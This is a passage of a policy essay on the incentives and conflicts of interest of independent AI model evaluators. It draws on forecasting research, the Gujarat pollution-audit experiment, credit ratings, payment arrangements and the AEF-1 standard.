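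For the Federal Reserve's staff, the same coefficients for growth were 0.24 and 0.22, and chance could explain both. Of the 11 series available for the Fed, only consumer prices and two kinds of government spending showed a significant bias of either kind. The Fed makes only one forecast at a time, so the estimates of its coefficients are less precise, and the test could have missed a small bias. But the Fed's b₁ for growth has the opposite sign from the professional forecasters'.

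Exaggeration can make an average forecast more accurate, because when each forecaster gives too much weight to private evidence, more of that evidence reaches the consensus, while the individual errors cancel out. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the mean squared error of the consensus on growth would have been about 47% higher if forecasters had reported honestly. So a group of evaluators can have an accurate consensus even if each of them exaggerates. In a revised version of the paper published in 2026, Gemmi and Valchev still attribute the biases to strategic reporting.

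### Innocent explanations

Overconfidence is the main rival explanation for exaggeration. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) attribute exaggeration to it in *Overconfidence in private information explains biases in professional forecasts*.

Besides the comparison with the Fed, Gemmi and Valchev offer one other piece of evidence that forecasters exaggerate deliberately and are not merely overconfident. Forecasters underweighted the last consensus more than they underweighted the latest official figures, although both were public. Someone trying to differ from other forecasters has a special reason to avoid the consensus, but overconfidence alone gives no obvious reason to treat the two differently. Many forecasters could still be both overconfident and exaggerating deliberately. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because an overconfident evaluator needs feedback on its past errors, while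 one that exaggerates to get attention needs different rewards.

Honest evaluators can appear to be herding because they share information. Evaluators that read the same risk report and run similar tests will largely agree, so agreement alone is poor evidence of shading. The tests in this section therefore compare reports with outcomes.

Common shocks are harder to deal with when an evaluator's reports all lie on the same side of the consensus. If AI progresses faster for a year than anyone expected, outcomes will exceed even the more worried reports. An honest evaluator whose reports were all above the consensus will then look as if it had herded, and it will have no reports below the consensus to offset this. The surprise can also make evaluators look lenient, because every evaluator's scores will have been too low on average.

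Evaluators can also start from different priors, so one that is sincerely more worried than its readers can overshoot without shading its reports. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated exaggeration because their model gives all forecasters the same prior.

Finally, a warning can look exaggerated if the developer acts on it. Naujoks and colleagues note that the overshoot test can similarly go wrong if companies adjust their reported earnings in response to analysts' forecasts. To avoid this, readers should test claims on a preserved copy of the model as it was on the day of the evaluation.

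### Tests that don't need outcomes

Few evaluators will ever have a hundred reports with clear outcomes, so it is more practical to compare an evaluator's reports across situations where its incentives differ.

An evaluator's staff could record a score before anyone outside sees their work, and an auditor could later compare it with the published score. Both scores draw on the same evidence, so luck in the outcome doesn't affect the comparison, and the auditor needs far fewer reports than a test against outcomes would require. If changes were equally likely in either direction, six scores would all move the same way only about 3% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation if an evaluator softened all six of its reports.

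Such a change isn't proof of shading, because the developer may have pointed out a real mistake. But developers have more reason to point out mistakes that make them look bad, so even if every correction is fair, the final reports could be too lenient. The evaluator should log each change, who asked for it and why, and search just as hard for its own errors that favor the developer.

Some of the records needed for this test already exist. Anyone can compare the two versions of METR's May 2026 review, and an auditor who could read METR's private reports to AI companies would learn what it left out of the public Frontier Risk Report. But METR may also have softened the private reports, because the companies would read them. A sealed internal score would be a better baseline, and an auditor could also use it to detect softening that happened before the developer saw a draft.

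Staff could each submit an anonymous score before their organisation agrees on a public one. If the public score is regularly closer to the consensus than the median anonymous score is, the organisation is probably herding.

Surveys of economists suggest that anonymity is not enough to prevent shading. Gemmi and Valchev report that when the European Central Bank asked its anonymous panel whether they prepared new forecasts for it, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they sent in their latest existing forecast. Marinovic and colleagues found more disagreement in the anonymous Philadelphia survey than in a survey that named its forecasters, the opposite of what we would expect if forecasters exaggerated only in public. An evaluator's staff would therefore have to give their scores before they had a public position to copy.

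Publishing names can also help reveal bias. Lakdawala, an economist at Wake Forest University, and colleagues studied nearly 40 years of the *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasting survey, which publishes forecasters' names. They identified the political affiliations of 122 economists and found that Republicans predicted faster growth under Republican presidents than Democrats did, which made the Republicans' forecasts less accurate. A good arrangement would give each person a permanent code, as the Philadelphia survey does, so that an auditor can track individuals without their names being published.

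METR's published reviews give joint conclusions, not individual staff members' scores. An internal poll would also have some of the weaknesses METR criticized in Anthropic's staff survey, because a small evaluator may have only a few people who know the subject.

**The same evaluator across clients.** If an evaluator depends on one developer for access or money and not on another, a reader can check whether it is more lenient with the first. The developers' models may differ in safety, so the comparison needs a second measurement of each, such as a back-check by someone else. If the evaluator's scores are half a point below the back-check for the developer it depends on and equal to it for the other, half a point is a reasonable estimate of its leniency. A comparison of this kind showed that most large underwriters picked better stocks among companies that weren't their clients.

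Evaluators would need to use the same tasks and scale for every developer, and to record what each developer provided and when that developer could end the relationship. They should also list evaluations that a developer stopped before publication, because the harshest reports may be the ones that are never published. METR may already have much of this information from its Frontier Risk Report, but it avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so outsiders can't run the test.

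*Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2010) found that share prices moved more when analysts changed their recommendations away from the consensus than when they moved closer to it. This suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and take departures from the consensus seriously. Most of the evidence of exaggeration comes from numerical forecasts rather than buy and sell recommendations, so both findings can be true. AI risk has no share price, but the nearest equivalent might be a prediction market on a specific claim, such as whether outsiders will break a model's safeguards within a month.

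**Randomised information.** An evaluator could let a random half of its staff read the developer's risk report before scoring a model, while the other half scored the model first. That would measure the developer's influence, but some of that influence is legitimate, since the report may contain good evidence. In *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025) designed a related experiment in which a random group of people forecasting German growth learn what share of forecasters had previously predicted lower growth than they did. Evaluators could similarly tell staff only where their scores ranked, without the reasons behind the other scores. Staff would then have less new evidence to learn from, although a careful person might still take an unusual ranking as a sign of a mistake.

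## Choose who selects and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that needs a developer's next contract has a reason to slant its report in the developer's favor, and readers may need years of records to notice the bias. Changing who picks and pays the evaluator could remove that reason. Economists have tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors.

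### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The old system looked sound on paper, as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes it. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. The auditor visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for filing a false report.

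But plants could shop around for an auditor. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants that stayed in the old system during the experiment paid about 24,000 on average. Taking all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so evidently many auditors were not taking them all.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

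1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could never compete for these audits themselves.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

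Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
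| Dust readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for suspended dust, but back-checks found that 59% were over it. The invented readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. One could look for the same pattern in AI evaluation by checking whether models' scores bunch just under the thresholds that would trigger extra safeguards.

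Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The same firms reported differently when their pay didn't depend on the plant, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

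Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives preliminary results from the researchers' second experiment, in which retired officials from the regulator inspected some plants more often. Inspections per plant rose from about two a year to about four, and the regulator cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. Sending more evaluators into AI companies may likewise achieve little if nothing happens to a company that gets a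 bad report.

### Which part of the package worked

The researchers tested the four changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Only the bonuses have any separate evidence. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules fell gradually during the first year as the plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. The other plants showed no such jump. The timing suggests that the bonuses had an effect, but something else could have changed at the start of the second year. Reporting had also improved from the first season, before the bonuses started, so they can't explain all of the improvement.

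For the rest, there is only a plausible argument that each change closes a loophole the others would leave open. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor who is paid a flat fee. Back-checks are weak if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to take the measurements.

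The old system in the experiment already included professional qualifications, regular recertification, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a certificate, yet more than a quarter of readings were still false passes. The same measures are unlikely to help much with AI evaluators as long as developers choose and pay them.

How often to back-check depends on what a false report is worth. Suppose an evaluator gains G by shading and loses L if someone exposes it. If a back-check happens with probability q and exposes the shading with probability d, shading doesn't pay when

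q × d × L > G

If a report has a one-in-five chance of being back-checked, and a back-check always exposes shading, the loss from being caught has to be more than five times the gain to deter shading. If a back-check exposes shading only half the time, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. AI evaluators are closer to the second case, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and the first team can always say it made a different judgment. A second team can fairly easily repeat a capability test on a preserved copy of the model, but to back-check a verdict on a company's internal practices, it would need the same access as the first.

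The bonus formula was also flawed because it averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the back-checks. An auditor who reported one pollutant too low and another too high could get a perfect score. A bonus formula for AI evaluators should score each claim separately.

The biggest obstacle to copying Gujarat's system is legal. A plant that refused to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. Most AI evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the evaluator it draws can decline. Gujarat also had dozens of auditing firms to draw from.

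### What happened to credit ratings

Companies that sell bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed that this can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest, because the issuer can get opinions from several agencies and publish only the most favorable one.

A developer could do the same. Suppose a model's true risk score is 2 and each evaluator's tests are as precise as the prior of 0. Honest evaluators will publish 1 on average, but their tests are noisy, so their scores will vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the developer consults several evaluators independently and releases only the lowest score, readers will see these averages:

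| Evaluators consulted | Average published score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.42 |

With five evaluators, the published score is lower than 0.5, the score an evaluator would give after a signal of 2 if it wanted to look skilled. Yet all five reported honestly, so testing each one's honesty would reveal nothing wrong.

Shopping for a favorable opinion helps only when opinions differ. Skreta and Veldkamp found that issuers have little reason to shop for credit ratings on simple assets, where agencies agree, and much more reason on complicated ones. AI evaluators will probably agree about whether a model can finish a coding task and disagree about whether it is scheming, so shopping is most likely on the questions where readers most need help. Having more agencies makes the problem worse because the issuer has more opinions to choose from.

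The remedy for developers shopping for favorable evaluations is to make them announce every evaluation before it starts, so that readers can ask what happened to any that go unpublished. Companies could withdraw silently from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which left room for something close to this kind of shopping.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, found that the fear of losing investors' trust stops a rating agency from inflating ratings only if a large share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main business, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings every time it can. Investors believe an agency with a strong reputation, so it can charge for leniency.

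By that reasoning, a large consultancy like Accenture would lose far more from a scandal than a small specialist that only evaluates AI models. But Accenture would have more reason to please the developer if it hoped to sell it other services, as auditors have often done with the companies they audit. Both kinds of evaluator also have less to fear than a rating agency, because bond defaults are public and a bad AI evaluation may never be discovered.

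Competition among evaluators doesn't necessarily make their reports more accurate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit ratings until Fitch grew into a serious rival. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch's share of an industry's ratings rose, the other two agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also tracked bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less accurately. One explanation is that an agency has less to lose by damaging its reputation when it expects a smaller share of future business.

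That finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argued that the industries where Fitch had gained most also differed in other ways, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for those differences. So it isn't established that competition made ratings worse, but this evidence gives little reason to expect competition to keep AI evaluators honest.

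The evidence that payment matters is a bit firmer. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found something similar inside a single agency. The staff who monitored complex debt products after their sale judged them more accurately than the business-minded team that had rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. An AI evaluator could separate the people who negotiate with developers from the people who write the verdict.

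### Who pays for the 2026 evaluations

AI evaluators' arrangements in 2026 range from ordinary consulting fees to no payment at all.

**Accenture.** Because Anthropic pays it, Accenture is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor under the old rules.

METR is funded by private donations and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. It refuses money from AI companies, including donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It does accept free use of developers' models, which is harder to replace than a fee because no donor can buy a test of an unreleased model.

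Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the six-week OpenAI pilot. According to Transluce, OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace.

Apollo Research's payment terms for the pilot are less clear. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to compensate all its outside assessors with cash, free model use or both, and some decline. Apollo may well have had such an offer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) commits six people for four months, or two person-years of work, so somebody is bearing a substantial cost.

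Apollo also has more commercial interests than it used to. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast. It set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. The companies whose models it evaluates are natural customers for that software.

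**Goodfire** studies what happens inside AI models as they work, and its terms are also unclear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money counts in favor of Goodfire's independence, but its owners know that OpenAI could try to buy it again.

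OpenAI says no payment ever depends on the results of an assessment. This rules out making payment depend on a favorable report, which the old Gujarat system allowed, but an evaluator may still worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. A similar reform of credit ratings had the same limit. Duflo and colleagues report that New York's attorney general reached an agreement in 2008 for rating agencies to collect their fees upfront. Agencies then had less to gain from a flattering rating on the current deal, but issuers could still take their next bond to another agency.

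The pilots have also changed payment more than selection. OpenAI chose the four organisations named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each member of Transluce's embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, though OpenAI can screen only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Developers need to be able to keep out spies, but a right of approval also makes it easy to keep out evaluators they find inconvenient. It would help if developers had to give a written reason for each refusal and evaluators could publish the number of refusals.

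Choosing the question can matter as much as choosing the evaluator. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes. An evaluator that isn't afraid to criticize the developer can still give a reassuring answer if the developer has steered it to the safest part of the company. OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

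### Other people's money

Every source of funds has its own way of bending a report.

| Who pays | What it removes | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The need to impress donors | A reason to please the developer |
| Donors | The need for the developer's fee | A reason to find what donors care about |
| All developers, through a levy | Any one developer's control of the fee | A reason to please whoever runs the fund |
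| A government | The need for fees and donations | A reason to fit the government's priorities |
| An insurer | The reward for playing down insured risks | A reason to neglect uninsured ones |

Donations suit an evaluator that is already well known. A new one has to get noticed before anyone will fund it, and the independent economic forecasters who depended on publicity made the boldest and least accurate forecasts. Multi-year grants would weaken the pressure to seek publicity, especially if the donor agreed not to look at the findings when deciding whether to renew. A donor who funds several evaluators with different outlooks would also be harder to flatter.

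Under a common levy, every developer pays into a fund by a fixed formula, perhaps a share of revenue, and the fund pays the evaluators. This option is the closest to the Gujarat package, though Gujarat didn't test a levy. The researchers there raised the money for the pool themselves, so the plants had no chance to lobby over how much to put in. AI developers would have that chance, and a few of them would supply most of the money. They might also press for a fee too low to pay for serious work. The Gujarat researchers worked out what the measurements cost, then set their fee at nearly twice the going rate.

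The fund would still need a way to assign evaluators. A lottery stops a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with more work, but it is less effective when only three organisations can test a model for biological risks, since the developer can try to win favour with all three. Replacing an evaluator also means losing the months it spent learning a company's systems. A sensible compromise would be to draw an evaluator by lot for a fixed term of two or three years that neither side can renew or cut short.

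Government institutes don't need fees from developers, but they often need developers' permission to test their models. CAISI renegotiated agreements to fit the Trump administration's plan, which shows that an institute's work can change with the government in power. A government may also hesitate to embarrass a company it regards as a national asset. METR draws on donors, a British institute and a European contract, so no single source has much power over it. This is probably safer than depending on the one source that looks most independent.

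Insurers are attractive candidates to select and pay the evaluator because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they lose only up to the policy's limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model causes $50 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, so the insurer has little reason to pay for a close study of the worst cases. An evaluator working for insurers would assess the risks of faulty customer-service agents well but would do badly on catastrophes, which no insurer could pay for.

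### Paying evaluators who find nothing

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) explains why a government that pays evaluators for each danger they uncover could drive good evaluators out of business.

In the model, each auditor decides whether to invest in good methods, which cost money but can detect unsafe behavior. AI companies see what kind of auditor they have, then decide how carefully to behave. The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. If companies behave safely because they have good auditors, the auditors find nothing, so they earn no rewards and can't recover their costs.

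Bova recommends paying every auditor except those that missed something they should have found. For illustration, suppose the reward is 3, good methods cost 1, and companies behave safely only when they face a good auditor. Suppose also that the government later discovers half of the dangers that poor auditors miss.

| Payment rule | Good auditor's profit | Poor auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Same fee for everyone | 2 | 3 |
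| Reward for each danger caught | −1 | 0 |
| Fee withheld after a discovered miss | 2 | 1.5 |

Only the last rule makes good methods worth paying for, and with these numbers it works as long as the government discovers more than a third of the misses. Bova stresses that the government must be able to monitor the AI market well. Back-checks are one way to discover misses before they lead to accidents. The Gujarat bonuses followed a related principle and paid an auditor as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for exposing a dirty one.

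The last rule has a drawback that Bova's summary doesn't address. An evaluator that loses its fee for missing a danger, but not for a false alarm, is safest if it reports danger whenever it is in doubt. The Gujarat formula also counted readings that were too high as errors, and an AI scheme should do the same.

Bova's main simulations have 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. The benefits were unchanged with about ten auditors but weaker with about ten companies. There are fewer than ten frontier developers, so the real benefits may be smaller than in the main simulations. In the model, auditors also slow companies down for little gain where the risks are low, though private auditors strike a better balance than a government regulating companies directly.

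### Who chooses under current law

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) is the most detailed plan for a profession of AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't choose a method.

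It also proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an auditor had to take on trust. The first is today's best practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, which the paper recommends as the near-term goal for leading developers, requires auditors to see more non-public information and examine the whole company. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. The levels would help readers notice when a confident verdict is based on thin evidence, but an evaluator with excellent access can still slant its report.

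The paper suggests an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accounting firms of American public companies. It would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If it also repeated some of the auditors' work, it would supply the back-checks that Gujarat's old system lacked. But the companies being audited would still choose and pay their auditors, as American public companies do. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress didn't make companies rotate their auditors when it created the board, although three former heads of the securities regulator had argued for it.

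The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would gain work if governments required audits. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and they also know the job. But the plan is much more specific about growing the profession than about who should pay it.

The law mostly leaves the choice to developers. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice appoint their own outside evaluators. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. The Illinois law requires audits, but the developer still commissions them.

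An exception is Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. In those cases, the developer can't choose a lenient evaluator. But the power is for particular investigations, and routine evaluations will far outnumber them.

Illinois would be a good place to try something closer to the Gujarat package, because developers there will have to undergo an audit even if they dislike the auditor. The state could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer by lot, charge the developer a fee set in advance, and send a second team to recheck a random fifth of the findings. It could also start with half of the developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat, but so few companies are above the $500 million threshold that it would take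 several years of audits to learn much from comparing the two halves.

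## Set the rules on conflicts of interest

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still employ someone who used to work there, is married to one of its managers or would like a job there. A rule can forbid such ties, keep the person off the evaluation (recusal), or let the person take part if the evaluator discloses the tie to readers. The main standard for AI evaluators relies heavily on disclosure, which experiments suggest can backfire.

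### What AEF-1 forbids and what it leaves to disclosure

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It comes with a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Transluce also founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

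The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman's critical essay *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) quotes or describes most of the clauses on conflicts of interest. Clause 2.3 is in Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

| Clause | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the developer | Forbidden |
| 2.3 | The evaluator's own conflict policy | Publish it and follow it |
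| 2.4 | Any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation | Disclose |
| 2.4(3) | A competitor's shares in the evaluator | Disclose |
| 2.4(5) | Evaluation staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Disclose |

Of these clauses, only 2.2 rules out a tie to the developer. A developer that owned a tenth of an evaluator probably wouldn't control it, so the evaluator could still do the evaluation if it disclosed the stake to readers. The question about staff who also work for the developer is in the disclosure clause, so an evaluator that answers "yes" doesn't seem to fail the standard either.

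Clause 2.3 leaves the content of the policy to each evaluator, and the policies differ. Transluce recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. Interests held through a spouse, partner or dependant count too. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also requires recusal for financial interests. Apollo accepts payment for its work, but not payment that depends on the findings. Outside its contracts, it takes no grants or investments from developers.

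METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. To test a conflict, staff write down its full details and how the person contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would trust the assessment materially less (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). The question is sensible, but METR's staff are poorly placed to answer it because they know and presumably like the colleague. They could show the write-up to a few outsiders before the work starts and ask them.

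### The open letter's stricter conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 is stricter than AEF-1 in two ways. Under the letter, no frontier AI company would own or govern an embedded evaluator, whereas AEF-1's clause 2.2 covers only the developer under evaluation. The letter also rules out other significant commercial business between frontier AI companies and embedded evaluators.

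The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly bars auditors of American public companies from selling services such as bookkeeping and valuation to the companies they audit. The letter doesn't define "significant", but the condition could affect Apollo if developers started buying a lot of its monitoring software.

The remaining conditions mostly cover access, publication, retaliation and the use of several evaluators. The letter is a request. Its signatories include people from Transluce, METR and SecureBio, but they signed in a personal capacity, so it doesn't commit even their own organisations.

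Anthropic set out its own test of independence in October, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator will struggle to meet the operational part because it needs the developer's systems, staff and permission to do its work.

### Past jobs

AEF-1's question about employment is in the present tense. Someone who left the developer last Friday can truthfully answer "no" on Monday.

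Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to the system card in which OpenAI reported its tests of GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated the same model.

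Most conflict policies have a look-back period. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. For an AI evaluator in December 2026, the same period would reach back to December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Almost anyone who has worked on a modern chatbot at a developer would have something to declare. Four years is fine for disclosure, but a four-year ban would exclude most of the people who know how these companies work.

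American auditing has a narrower rule that would suit AI better. A former employee of a company can join the firm that audits it, but can't help audit any period when they worked there. An equivalent rule for AI would stop people from evaluating models or safeguards they had helped to build or test. It would probably have kept Hewitt off the evaluation of GPT-4o. Whether it would have applied to Cunningham depends on what he had worked on at OpenAI.

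Past employment can bias an evaluator in either direction. A former employee who still holds shares has a reason to be lenient, but one who resigned in protest may be too harsh. Readers need to know roughly what the person did and whether they still hold shares, because readers can't work out which way to correct from the old employer's name alone.

### Job offers

One evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, as Bak-Coleman notes, but correctly answered "no" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, because the evaluator was only discussing a job. Readers learned of the talks through METR's own policy of disclosing whatever conflicts remain, rather than through the checklist.

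The timing made the tie more serious. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering in history, and a job there would presumably have come with shares. But it is hard to say which way this would have biased METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, because such a finding may please investors but alarm regulators.

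Accountants have a stricter rule. Under the American profession's code of conduct, an auditor who discusses a job with a client must tell the audit firm and leave the audit until the job is no longer a possibility. There is some evidence that such a rule is needed. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, they rated their future employers higher than other agencies did, but they didn't inflate their ratings of other companies.

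A cooling-off period covers jobs that nobody has discussed yet. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked for the firm on the company's audit within the previous year. The person may take the job, but the company then needs a new auditor.

Copying this rule exactly could let a developer get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one of its staff. A better rule would have the developer agree in advance not to hire anyone from the evaluation team for a year unless the evaluator publicly consents. Lawyers would need to check such an agreement carefully, because California, where METR and Anthropic are based, makes it hard for employers to restrict where people work next.

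### Competitors with a stake

Clause 2.2 forbids control of an evaluator by the developer under evaluation, but not by that developer's rivals. As Bak-Coleman points out, OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaching the clause.

The nearest real case is much milder. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The open letter says frontier companies shouldn't "own" an evaluator, but it doesn't say whether a small shareholding counts.

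An evaluator has a reason to be harsh on a company if that company's rival owns a stake in the evaluator. But Goodfire also has a reason to please OpenAI, which reportedly wanted to buy it, and outsiders can't tell which pressure is stronger.

When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. AI evaluators could similarly let a conflicted specialist explain the technical evidence while colleagues decide what it means.

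### Family and friends

Transluce's recusal rule covers money held by a spouse, partner or dependant, but doesn't mention parents, siblings or close friends. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has to evaluate an AI company they used to own part of. The evaluator gave their shares to a sister who still works there. No specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal this conflict.

American auditing rules on investments mostly cover an auditor's spouse or partner and dependants. The rules on jobs also cover parents, siblings and adult children, so an auditor can't work on a company's audit if their brother is its finance director.

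Friendship is harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest, and that METR might have to recuse itself under that standard.

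Gyges praises METR's candor, but a general statement about "some staff" doesn't tell readers whether the person who wrote a particular finding was criticising a friend's work. Publishing everyone's friendships and past relationships would be too intrusive. Staff could instead report them in confidence to someone outside the organisation, who would decide on recusals and publish the number. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR for conflicts and make the results public.

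Recusal works badly when the head of the organisation has the conflict of interest, because staff know what their boss would like to read and the boss decides on their promotions. In that case, the board or another evaluator should supervise the work.

### Donors who own shares in developers

Unlike METR, Transluce accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In 2025, unconditional donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6%. Few organisations publish such figures about themselves, and Transluce deserves credit for doing so. But the figures cover only donors who were employees when they gave. They would leave out an outside investor, or someone who left Anthropic with valuable shares and donated a month later.

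Bak-Coleman complains more broadly that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators. A chart in the first essay traces these links across the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman made it with a lot of help from AI and invites corrections.

Gyges traces one such chain to METR. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, which then gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR all along but admits having no proof.

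A donor who owns shares in a developer can lose much more from a harsh report than they gave the evaluator. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $1 million and owns $200 million of a developer's shares. A report that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the donor $4 million. But people who fund research into AI's dangers may well care more about the dangers than about their shares, and so want harsh reports. METR names many of its donors, but readers would also need to know which of them have large holdings in developers.

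### Access that the developer can withdraw

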